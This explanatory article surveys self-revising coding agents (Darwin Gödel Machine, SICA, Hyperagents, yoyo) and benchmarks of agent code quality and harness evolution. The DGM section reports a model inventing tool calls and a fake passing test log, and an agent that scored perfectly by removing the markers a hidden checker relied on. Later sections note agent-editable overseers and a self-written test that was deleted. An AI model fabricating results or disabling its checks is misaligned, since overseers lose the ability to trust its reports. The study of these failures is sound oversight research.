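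In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it wrote a log showing that six tests had passed, although none had run. The false log then becomes part of the conversation, and the model treats its fix as verified.

Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a remedy. They ran 150 iterations and scored agents on three SWE-bench tasks instead of up to 200. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding such inventions. If its logs contained none, it could earn another point for using tools in every call to Claude, so the highest possible average was 2.0.

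To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the harness add special markers to the conversation whenever a tool actually ran. A model that invents a call tends to copy the format it has seen, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text indicates that the call was invented. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code, because agents had exploited the score more often when they could see that code.

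The agent called node 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried remedies such as deleting invented calls from the model's text. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two self-revisions, but it had not solved the problem. Its last edit removed the markers that the hidden checker used to detect invented calls.

The edit looks harmless. It replaces three marked log entries with a single structured one that holds the same tool name, input and result. According to a comment, the code now uses a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer who did not know that the checker depended on the markers might well have welcomed this as a tidier log. The edit plainly broke an instruction, but it does not show whether the model meant to defeat the check.

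*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, credits the traceable lineage for the discovery. Because every edit was recorded, the team could look up what had changed just before the score became perfect. The short lineage made this easier, since they had only two edits to read.

The record did not prevent the edit, however. Node 114 had the highest score in the run until people looked at its code, and Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such cheating needs more work. Someone also needed a reason to look. A perfect score after two edits is suspicious, but an edit that hid a quarter of the invented calls and raised the score from 1.3 to 1.5 might have passed as ordinary progress.

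Hiding the checker was not enough, because the checker relied on markers written by code in a file the agent could edit. Putting that code in a protected file would have prevented this particular edit. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar idea for future work, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Which parts stay fixed

An auditor has to read a fixed part only once, but an editable part may differ in every agent. In the DGM, the fixed parts include the foundation model's weights, the formula for choosing parents, the condition for entering the archive and the prompt for diagnosis. The auditor therefore knows that every self-revision began with the same kind of request and was held to the same condition for entering the archive. The agent's tools, prompts and workflow can all change. The paper's ethics statement makes this boundary slightly unclear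 because it includes "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement without explaining what the phrase covers.

Later versions could also edit their own search procedure. Zhang and colleagues say they kept it fixed because evolving it would have needed far more computation, and they describe making it editable as a promising next step.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a system called SICA that also keeps an archive but has no open-ended exploration. The best agent so far always makes the next revision. SICA measures "best" by a utility that combines the benchmark score $p$ with the average cost $c$ in dollars and time $t$ in seconds per task:

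$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

If a task times out, its utility is halved. An extra dollar per task lowers the utility by 0.025, as much as a five-point drop in the percentage score, and an extra minute lowers it as much as a ten-point drop. These penalties discourage some kinds of growth, such as longer prompts that cost more to process. Code that adds little cost or time is barely penalized, however hard it is to read.

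SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. These figures are not comparable with the DGM's because the tasks, the starting agent and the limits on time and cost differed. Robeyns and colleagues note that their five-minute limit probably held down the initial score and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. They also suggest that a tool SICA wrote to find definitions by parsing Python code may have exploited the benchmarks' heavy use of Python. On maths and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well, new components for structured reasoning brought little improvement and may have interfered with the model's own reasoning.

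Robeyns and colleagues also report path dependence. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. In some runs, the agent fixated on caching open files, and a poor start like this tended to lower the quality of later suggestions. An auditor may therefore have to look many versions back to find the reason for a late edit. The DGM can leave a poor line of ideas by branching from another agent, although a version of the DGM that imitated SICA's rule by always choosing the best agent as the parent still reached 39.7% on SWE-bench.

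SICA keeps the weights fixed, and the published algorithm uses the same rule for choosing the next agent throughout, but its monitoring can change. An overseer, which is a language model, checks the running agent every 30 seconds by default and can warn it or cancel its work. People can also follow each step in a web interface. These are useful for supervision, but Robeyns and colleagues state that the initial agent's oversight mechanisms were themselves open to self-improvement. An auditor would have to confirm that version 15 still has version 0's overseer, with the same instructions and powers. Two of the benchmarks are also stored in the agent's codebase, so the auditor should check whether the agent could edit those too.

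*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM by making the improvement procedure editable. It combines two agents in one program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that decides how to revise the program, including its own part. In the DGM, the designers wrote the prompt that asks for one improvement in the form of an issue. A hyperagent can rewrite the corresponding instructions, and it then uses the new ones when it revises itself again.

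The purpose is to make self-improvement work outside programming. A DGM agent that gets better at fixing bugs should also get better at editing itself, because both are coding tasks. An agent that gets better at other work may not get better at revising its own code, so that skill has to improve separately.

An auditor can still treat the DGM's structure of exploration as fixed, since *Hyperagents* describes keeping the growing archive and the ability to branch from earlier agents. Everything from the diagnosis to the finished edit may differ between one agent and the next. If a change at step 10 makes the meta agent stop considering alternatives and always ask for another tool, the edits at steps 11 to 40 may each look sensible, but an auditor who reads only the edits to the task agent would miss the reason for all the new tools. The lineage therefore has to include every version of the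 meta agent, and the auditor has to read those versions first.

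## yoyo: from 200 lines to over 100,000 in 107 days

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks and reached its best agent in six edits. yoyo, a coding agent, has been revising its own harness in public for months, since 28 February 2026. Its developer, who posts as liyuanhao and publishes under the account yologdev, started it as an example program of about 200 lines in the programming language Rust. AI models wrote the code added after that, and according to yologdev's *yoyo*, the project's front page, the program had more than 100,000 lines by day 107.

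yoyo has no archive of competing agents and no benchmark score. There is one current version, and a change becomes part of it if the program still compiles and passes its tests. The goal, as yologdev's *Who I Am* puts it, is to rival Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The same file defines success as a real developer choosing yoyo for real work, but the acceptance rule does not measure that.

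### A session, and what people control

yologdev's *scripts/evolve.sh*, a script that the agent may not edit, runs each session. In the spring of 2026, a timer started the script every hour, but it normally stopped at once unless eight hours had passed since the last scheduled session. The script first checks that the program compiles and passes its tests. It then calls yoyo, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the default foundation model, to assess the code and plan a few tasks. Assessment and planning share 20 minutes, and each task then gets up to 20 minutes.

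yologdev's *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees* describes the checks that follow. The agent compiles and tests the program after every edit, and it commits a change only if both steps succeed. The script checks the result again at the end of the session. If something is broken, the agent gets three attempts to repair it, and then the script restores the source files to their state at the start of the session. After each upload, GitHub repeats the tests and runs a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious code.

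People control the goal, the agent's written rules, the script and the settings for GitHub's checks, all of which are in protected files. Users can submit bug reports and requests, and their votes affect which ones the agent handles first. Sponsors can pay for an extra session. But the agent chooses its own tasks, and the published loop has no step where a person approves a change. The list of protected files doesn't include the tests, so the agent writes most of the checks its own changes have to pass.

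The part of the harness that runs the basic loop and calls the foundation model is outside the experiment, in a separate library by the same developer, yologdev's *yoagent 0.15.0*. An auditor has to read that library too, although yoyo's line count excludes it.

### The growth series

The day 4 figures come from the developer's announcement, *My 200-line baby agent has one goal* (liyuanhao, 2026), and the later figures come from successive versions of the project's front page. All are self-reported. The last column shows the average net growth since the previous row.

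| Day | Date in 2026 | Lines of Rust | Tests | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 February | about 200 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 4 March | over 1,500 | not given | about 325 |
| 19 | 19 March | over 18,000 | 832 | about 1,100 |
| 24 | 24 March | over 31,000 | 1,346 | about 2,600 |
| 37 | 6 April | over 42,000 | over 1,700 | about 850 |
| 107 | 15 June | over 100,000 | over 3,800 | about 830 |

On day 107 the program had 71 source files. It had grown by a net average of about 930 lines a day, or (100,000 − 200) / 107. The experiment continued, and on day 179, in late August, yologdev was still tagging releases about three hours apart.

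The counts are rough because the front page often lagged behind the code. yologdev published the day 36 release with figures from day 24. The day 37 figures come from yologdev's page for a release that came out on day 50, and that page lists 15 modules in one place and 29 in another. The agent also keeps a journal, yologdev's *$ yoyo --status*, which records 20,100 lines on day 19 and nearly 50,000 on day 50. Using the journal's count for day 19 lowers the calculated growth rate for the next five days from 2,600 lines a day to about 2,200.

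Growth slowed after day 24 but then held steady, averaging about 830 lines a day through day 107. Part of the early burst came from more frequent sessions. Day 22 had eleven, compared with the three a day that an eight-hour gap allows. Relative to the program's size, growth slowed a great deal, since the program more than doubled between days 19 and 37 and then took most of the next 70 days to double again. This looks more like linear growth than the quadratic growth Langdon measured in genetic programming, though six rough figures aren't enough to be sure.

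The line counts include tests, because Rust programmers usually put a module's tests in the same file as the module. On day 38, one file had 3,383 lines, of which only 746 were the program itself. The other 2,600 or so held 226 tests, averaging nearly 12 lines each. If tests elsewhere are about as long, the 3,800 tests on day 107 would take up around 44,000 of the 100,000 lines. The remaining 56,000 or so would be the program, which would have grown by about 520 lines a day. The tests and the program seem to have grown together, since the total number of lines per test was about 22 on day 19 and 26 on day 107.

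### Why this loop favours growth

To track its goal, the agent keeps a file of things that Claude Code can do and yoyo cannot, and reads it when planning a session. Each missing feature is a reason to add code. Users also tend to request something new, or a fix that adds a check. The notes for the release covering days 87 to 132 list 14 additions, five improvements and five fixes, and have no heading for removals.

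None of the agent's eight written rules limits size or calls for readable code. One requires every change to compile and pass the tests, and another requires the agent to write tests before it adds a feature. A further rule, on the safety page, forbids deleting existing tests. Taken literally, this makes features very hard to remove, because if the agent deletes a command, the tests for that command fail and the agent is not allowed to delete them. Adding a second command next to the first avoids this problem. Genetic programming research offers other explanations for why programs grow under selection, but here the written rules are enough to favour additions.

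The linter slightly counteracts this, because it flags unused code. But a programmer can silence the warning with a one-line annotation, and the agent often did. On day 34 the agent removed 17 of these annotations, in each case either connecting the unused code to the rest of the program or deleting it.

Passing tests also do not show that a feature works. On day 24 the agent added an audit log meant to record every tool call with its time, duration and result. It came with eight tests of the code that shortens long entries. Ten days later, the agent discovered that the log stayed empty even when switched on, because no code passed the setting to the part of the program that runs the tools.

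### Refactoring, dead code and a test that undid commits

The agent reorganises its code, which makes files easier to navigate but barely changes the total number of lines. Between days 10 and 13, it cut the main file from about 3,400 lines to 770 by moving code into other files. On day 15 it cut the file for user commands from 2,785 lines to 257. By day 38 that file had grown to 3,496 lines, mostly because of accumulated tests, and by day 41 the agent had cut it to 834. The session that split the commands file on day 15 added a net 3,150 lines because it also built a new memory feature.

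One large deletion may not have lasted. On day 22 the agent wrote that it had split its text-formatting file into three parts and then removed more than 3,000 lines of leftover duplicates, but a later entry that day listed the split as unsuccessful. The file list in yologdev's *yoyo-agent 0.1.4*, a release from day 28, shows a single formatting file, and the journal for that day gives its length as 6,916 lines. The journal doesn't explain the discrepancy, so an auditor would have to check the commits.

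A wrong diagnosis also left code behind. Around day 38, the agent concluded that the hourly timer was killing its sessions halfway through. It wrote a time budget to stop sessions cleanly, connected it to three retry loops and added tests. Only the protected script could switch the budget on, so the agent asked a person to do it. The next day it added the setting to the help text. On day 40 somebody pointed out that the cancelled sessions had never started, because GitHub was only removing duplicates from a queue. The agent checked the logs and admitted the mistake, but it kept the code, which it called "inert but harmless". The code is bloat, although every change had passed the tests.

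On day 42, one session produced 30 commits but no lasting change. Each time the agent committed a change, a revert undid it, and the agent applied it again. This went on for seven sessions and affected even a change to the documentation. The agent first blamed tests that failed at random, but after fixing those it had no explanation. The cause was a test it had written to prevent faults. Whenever the test suite ran, this test made the version-control system undo the latest commit in the real project, so checking a change also removed it.

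The agent removed the test, although the wording of its own rule forbade this, and on day 45 added a guard that blocks such commands while tests run in the project folder. The episode makes the history of 2,728 commits harder to audit. The history records the reverts, but many of the commits repeatedly apply and revert the same change, and the reasons in the journal were wrong for several days. yologdev has published a demonstration of a more structured record, which links each change to the failure it addresses, the test that validates it and a person's decision to approve it.

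### The case that the growth is justified

The features and tests in yoyo may justify its 100,000 lines. The original 200 lines had no error handling, no permission system and support for only one model provider. By day 50, yoyo had 68 commands and worked with about a dozen providers. It could also ask before changing a file and recover a conversation after a crash. Users requested some of these features. When one asked for deeper code analysis, the agent wrote 550 lines to provide it. Tests also make up a large share of the code, and most programmers would be glad to have them.

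Software that people maintain also grows, and by comparison yoyo's growth is unusual mainly for its speed. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied IBM's OS/360 operating system with László Belady in the 1970s, described the pattern in what became eight laws of software evolution. The laws generalise from observed projects and concern programs used for real-world work. Three of them state that such a program must keep adapting or become less useful (continuing change), must keep expanding its functions to satisfy its users (continuing growth), and becomes more complex as it changes unless somebody works to prevent this (increasing complexity).

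A more important difference may be that no person has to understand yoyo's code before a change goes in. Under another of Lehman's laws, the conservation of familiarity, growth per release tends to stay within limits because developers need to keep understanding the program, and rapid growth weakens that understanding. This limit doesn't apply to yoyo. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need nearly five hours a day just to read its 930 new lines. The agent may face a limit of its own, since on day 4 it found its first large file, at 1,500 lines, hard to work with. But it split the code across more files, and the total kept growing.

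The feature count is also a weak defence, because users could not reach some features. On day 49 the agent found that its help page listed only 36 of its 68 commands. Until day 48, typing `yoyo help` in a terminal produced no output. On day 39 the agent found that connecting to a standard file server ended the session, because two of the server's tools had the same names as yoyo's own. Support for external tool servers had existed for weeks by then.

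### Measurements that would separate useful growth from bloat

yoyo's release pages count lines, tests and commands, but they do not say how well the agent performs. The agent wrote a small benchmark script on day 21 and deleted it the next day in response to a user's issue. The most informative experiment would be to run old and new releases on the same held-out tasks with the same foundation model. The old releases are public, so anyone could do this. Holding the model fixed matters because a newer model could raise the score even if the extra harness code did nothing. If the release from day 107 solved no more tasks than the one from day 19, most of the growth would look like bloat, at least for those tasks. Some features, such as permission prompts, protect users without raising a score and would need tests of their own.

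It would also help to count program lines separately from test lines and compare them with what the program can do. The journal allows a rough comparison by number of commands. On day 8, yoyo had about 5,700 lines for 27 commands, or 211 lines per command. By day 50, it had about 735 lines per command. This increase is a reason to look further but does not prove bloat, because later commands may do more and much of the code serves no particular command.

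An auditor could then identify which code matters by recording what runs during ordinary use, or by removing one component at a time and repeating the held-out tasks. This would quickly reveal the unused time budget. The project already uses mutation testing, which puts small deliberate faults into the code and counts how many the tests miss. That measures how thorough the tests are, but not whether the features they cover are useful.

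Code duplication is worth plotting separately over time. On day 36 the agent fixed a bug that crashed the program when it cut text in the middle of a non-English character or an emoji. It found the same mistake in seven files and wrote that the whole codebase now used a safe method. The release notes for days 101 and 102 list more repairs of the same kind, so the agent had either missed some copies or written new ones.

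Another measure is how much work each accepted change takes. If the code is becoming harder to modify, the agent should need more sessions, model calls or reverts for changes of similar size. One feature, which switches to a backup model provider when the first one fails, took six plans and three reverted attempts before the agent completed it on day 31. It added a net 177 lines to a program of about 38,000. One feature doesn't establish a trend, but someone could use the commit history to calculate the same figures for every feature since the first week.

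## SlopCodeBench: how code changes when agents keep extending it

yoyo is a single project with nothing to compare it to, so its history can't show whether its growth is typical of coding agents. A benchmark called SlopCodeBench gives many agents the same series of requirements and measures the code after every step. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total.

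At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the folder as it left it, and it has to extend its own program. It doesn't see the conversation from earlier checkpoints, so the code is its only record of past decisions.

One problem asks for a code search tool. The first checkpoint only requires finding exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rework it at the second and fifth checkpoints, while an agent that writes a separate component for each language can mostly add new components.

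The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests. There is no acceptance rule, so whatever code the agent leaves in the folder becomes the starting point for the next checkpoint, even if it fails every test.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ gets a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

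$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 19, which gives the function a mass of 190, and simple functions whose masses also add up to 190. The program's erosion is 0.5. If a programmer splits the large function into two 50-line halves, each with a complexity of 10, neither half counts toward erosion, which drops to zero. The program still has all its branches, so a low score does not mean that the whole program is simple.

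Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{total lines}}$$

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 15 in both groups, its verbosity is 75 / 200, or 0.375.

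### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (one agent's path through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the mean complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Any growing program is likely to gain some complex functions, but erosion is a share, so its rise means complexity became more concentrated. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns barely changed.

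No agent passed all the tests for any problem. The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, at 66.8%. Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later requirements may be harder, so messy code didn't necessarily cause the drop in pass rate.

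Newer models write less redundant code, but the complexity of their code is still concentrated. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*, which showed these results for GPT-5.5 and four newer models in November 2026. The newer models ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.5. The last row gives the averages for 473 open-source Python repositories that Orlanski and colleagues measured for comparison.

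| Model or group | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Human repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository, but its erosion is well above the human average. Results also depend on the amount of reasoning. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at a medium reasoning setting. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code declines more slowly.

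In the original study, agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, about twice the human figures. The agents' erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled commits in the human repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories and verbosity in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

The comparison of rates is rough. The agents' programs were new and small, so one feature could shift a ratio a lot, while most of the repositories were established projects. High verbosity can also be deliberate. The Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

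### A function that grew from 38 to 240 lines

In a problem called forge, the agent builds a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7's first version had a `main()` function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. The function used Python's standard library to read the command-line options, then chose which command to run.

Over the next seven checkpoints, the specification added more options and resource types, and the complexity of `main()` rose every time. By the eighth checkpoint, `main()` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the standard library with its own loop, which handled seven options. Each option needed two branches because a user can type either `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, and the agent repeated the pair seven times instead of writing a shared helper. Below the loop, nested conditions selected the resource type and then the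 command.

The function's mass went from about 80 to about 1,425, an 18-fold increase for roughly six times as many lines.

A shorter, invented example shows why copied branches are harder to review. Suppose an agent's harness must keep all file operations inside the folder `/work/`:

```python
if tool == "read":
    if not path.startswith("/work/"):
        return "denied"
    return read(path)
elif tool == "write":
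    if not path.startswith("/work/"):
        return "denied"
    return write(path, text)
elif tool == "delete":
    if not path.startswith("/work/"):
        return "denied"
    return delete(path)
```

The path `/work/../home/notes.txt` passes the check because it starts with `/work/`, but it leads outside the folder, since `..` means "go up one level". A later self-revision fixes this by resolving the path first, but only for `read` and `write`. The reviewer sees two correct changes in the diff, which may not show the unfixed check for `delete` because a diff includes only the changed lines and a few around them. To notice the missing fix, the reviewer has to know that a third copy of the check exists or search for it.

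With a helper, the rule appears once:

```python
def check(path):
    if not path.startswith("/work/"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return path

if tool == "read":
    return read(check(path))
elif tool == "write":
    return write(check(path), text)
elif tool == "delete":
    return delete(check(path))
```

The fix now changes one line and covers all three operations. If a later edit adds a `move` command that doesn't call `check`, the omission is also easier to spot because the other three operations do call it.

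### Instructions lower the level but not the rate

Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks, heavy nesting and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt tells it to plan before coding, write a simple solution and then refactor. The agent received its prompt again at every checkpoint.

The anti-slop prompt reduced average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Verbosity also fell by roughly 30%. The plan-first prompt had a smaller effect on both measures. But the code still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved from start to finish.

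The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%. The share of checkpoints fully solved fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the plan-first prompt.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may partly explain why the decline continued. From the second checkpoint on, it includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages cleaning up older code. It also lists "a ton of helper methods" among the things to minimise, although `main()` in forge needed a helper. But the code also declined under the plan-first prompt, which calls for refactoring, so better wording alone may not be enough. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two software architectures under four sets of instructions and finds that the size of a prompt's effect also depends on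 which architecture the agent is changing.

Frequent measurements work much better, at least at reducing measured erosion. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer, mostly smaller models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Each time the agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. In a control group that received equally frequent reminders without any measurements, final erosion was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. For the fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminders alone brought erosion down to 0.05.

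Most of this gain came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, in both groups, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for the three models other than Haiku. Some of the simplification was real, since those models' programs also had 14% to 21% less branching in total. Splitting can also help a reviewer, because small functions are easier to test individually, but a reader may have to jump between twenty of them to follow one command.

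The reports did not clearly improve correctness. When the agents also received reports on untested code, the pooled pass rate was 1.7 points lower than with reminders alone. This difference could be due to chance, although a second analysis suggests a small real drop. Reports on untested code alone slightly increased erosion. A self-revising agent whose acceptance rule requires more tests but ignores complexity might therefore end up with better-tested code that is harder to read.

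### Whether messy code hinders the next agent

In SlopCodeBench, erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will succeed. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate is −0.018, and with that checkpoint's cost a weak 0.167. Program length predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

Two other studies from 2026 tested more directly whether agents struggle with agent-written code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the human version and the rewritten one. Agents did worse on the rewritten version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

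Changes in how the program checks its inputs or handles errors helped predict which version would fail, while differences in complexity did not. For example, where the human code raises an error for a missing value, the agent's code might silently continue with an empty one. When a rewrite contained such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But Patel and colleagues could link only about a fifth of the failures they examined to these changes, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

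*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, and the gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass.

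The cause seems to have been broken code more than messy code. In 68% of cases, the agent's starting code failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents almost never fixed these failures. When the starting code passed those tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. None of the six properties that Pan and colleagues measured, including complexity and the size of the earlier change, predicted when an agent would do worse on its own code.

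The two studies disagree about code that passes its tests, since Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even there, but they agree that complexity is not the main problem for the next agent. Both used short series of changes, mostly within projects that people had built, which may have kept the code in better shape than in SlopCodeBench. Agents can follow an existing style. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* reports that agents revising ABC, a mature chip-design program, closely matched its naming and formatting, although this is the developers' own judgement and concerns style, not complexity.

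None of these experiments included human review of the code. An agent may keep working on a program long after a person can no longer follow it, so continued success at new tasks is poor evidence that people can still audit the program.

### When the agent runs on the code it edits

SlopCodeBench covers only part of self-revision. Its agents extend code they wrote earlier, but they run on a separate harness, such as Claude Code, that stays intact however bad that code becomes. When an agent revises its own code, a fault in that code can also make the agent worse at the next revision.

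The 240-line `main()` runs about as well as a tidy version, so messy code alone would not make the editor worse. The editor gets worse when the mess leads to faults, or when prompts and tool descriptions grow so long that each call costs more. Such differences in cost can be large. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison of three harnesses in which the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

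This feedback could speed up the decline or expose it sooner, probably depending on where the fault is. If an edit breaks the tool that writes files, the agent can't make its next edit, and even a simple acceptance rule will catch the problem. A fault that spoils one edit in twenty could pass as normal variation and then make later faults more likely. The results from Pan and colleagues suggest that agents would leave many of these faults in place. A fault in a safeguard, such as the unfixed check for `delete`, may never affect the agent's score, so feedback would not expose it.

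SlopCodeBench is also limited by its length, with three to eight checkpoints per problem, while self-revising agents may go through a hundred revisions. Erosion can't keep rising at the measured rate for that long, because from an average of 0.68 it would reach its maximum of 1 after about 12 more checkpoints. For long lineages, the complexity of the largest functions would be more informative than erosion. Self-revising agents also don't face a new outside requirement at every step, so they could spend some revisions on cleaning up if their acceptance rule rewarded it.

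The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments suggest a way to measure the feedback directly. A study could compare erosion and verbosity in the full system with those in the version where the first agent wrote every edit. This would show whether code degrades faster when the agent editing it also runs on it.

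## Agents evolved on Terminal-Bench: overfitting to the test tasks

In SlopCodeBench every change stays in the code, whatever its effect, but most self-revising agents keep a change because it raised a score. An auditor of those agents also needs to know whether a higher score means a better agent. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as building a C compiler or recovering records from a damaged database. Each task has tests that check whether the agent succeeded. Earlier studies had evolved harnesses on tasks like these and then reported scores on the same tasks.

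### A flat score on 34 held-out tasks

Wang and colleagues used an existing method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which starts from a harness whose only tool runs shell commands. In each round, the agent attempts every training task once, a second agent reads the logs and writes up the causes of failure, and a third agent edits the harness. All three run on the same foundation model. The researchers switched off the part of AHE that searches for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark, so every gain had to come from the agent's own edits.

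The agents evolved over five rounds on 45 tasks, and 10 validation tasks were used to pick the best version. The remaining 34 tasks were held out. The scores are averages over two runs.

| Foundation model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

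Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt. Doubling the number of rounds did not help; the evolved harness then scored 63.0% with Opus.

The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each harness had 204 attempts across the three models. If the attempts are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. The validation step was also weak because it used only ten tasks. A single success or failure moves the score by ten points, so the method may have failed to select a better harness.

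### Evolving the harness or just trying again

Evolution takes a lot of computation because the agent attempts every task again in each round. Wang and colleagues therefore compared it with giving the original harness the same number of attempts. In this comparison, they used all 89 tasks for both evolution and scoring.

When the agents could not see any test results, harness evolution lowered the average score from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4 lost more than five points. The simplest alternative, making five attempts per task and letting the model choose one, raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%.

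When test results were available, evolution raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 69.7%, while five attempts per task with an unchanged harness reached 82.0%. The 69.7% is the success rate of single attempts, but the 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of its five attempts passed. A fairer comparison counts the tasks that the agent solved at least once during the five rounds of evolution, which gives 79.0%. Even by that count, editing the harness between attempts solved no more tasks than leaving it unchanged.

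But repeated attempts do not fully replace a better harness, because a user with a new task often has no tests for choosing among five answers. An evolved harness would help that user if its gains carried over to new tasks, so the held-out result matters more than this comparison.

### Memorised fixes, or fixes that change little

Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encode task-specific shortcuts. Their clearest examples come from a variant that revises the harness for one task at a time. After the agent damaged a database it was supposed to repair, the variant added instructions to back up the files before opening them and to check that all 11 records were there. Backing up the files is good advice for any database, but the record count applies only to that task. For the task of building a C compiler, the variant added the exact version number of a program to install.

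The edits in ordinary harness evolution were less specific. The meta agent, which edits the harness, told the agent to produce its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them. When such advice stopped helping, the meta agent added code that blocked the agent from finishing while an output file was missing. These rules are sensible, but some hard tasks remained unsolved, and the growing prompt may have offset some of the rules' benefit.

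The held-out score may have stayed flat partly because the edits did little even on the tasks used for evolution, where the success rate of single attempts rose by only 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell tool and a short prompt may be enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve.

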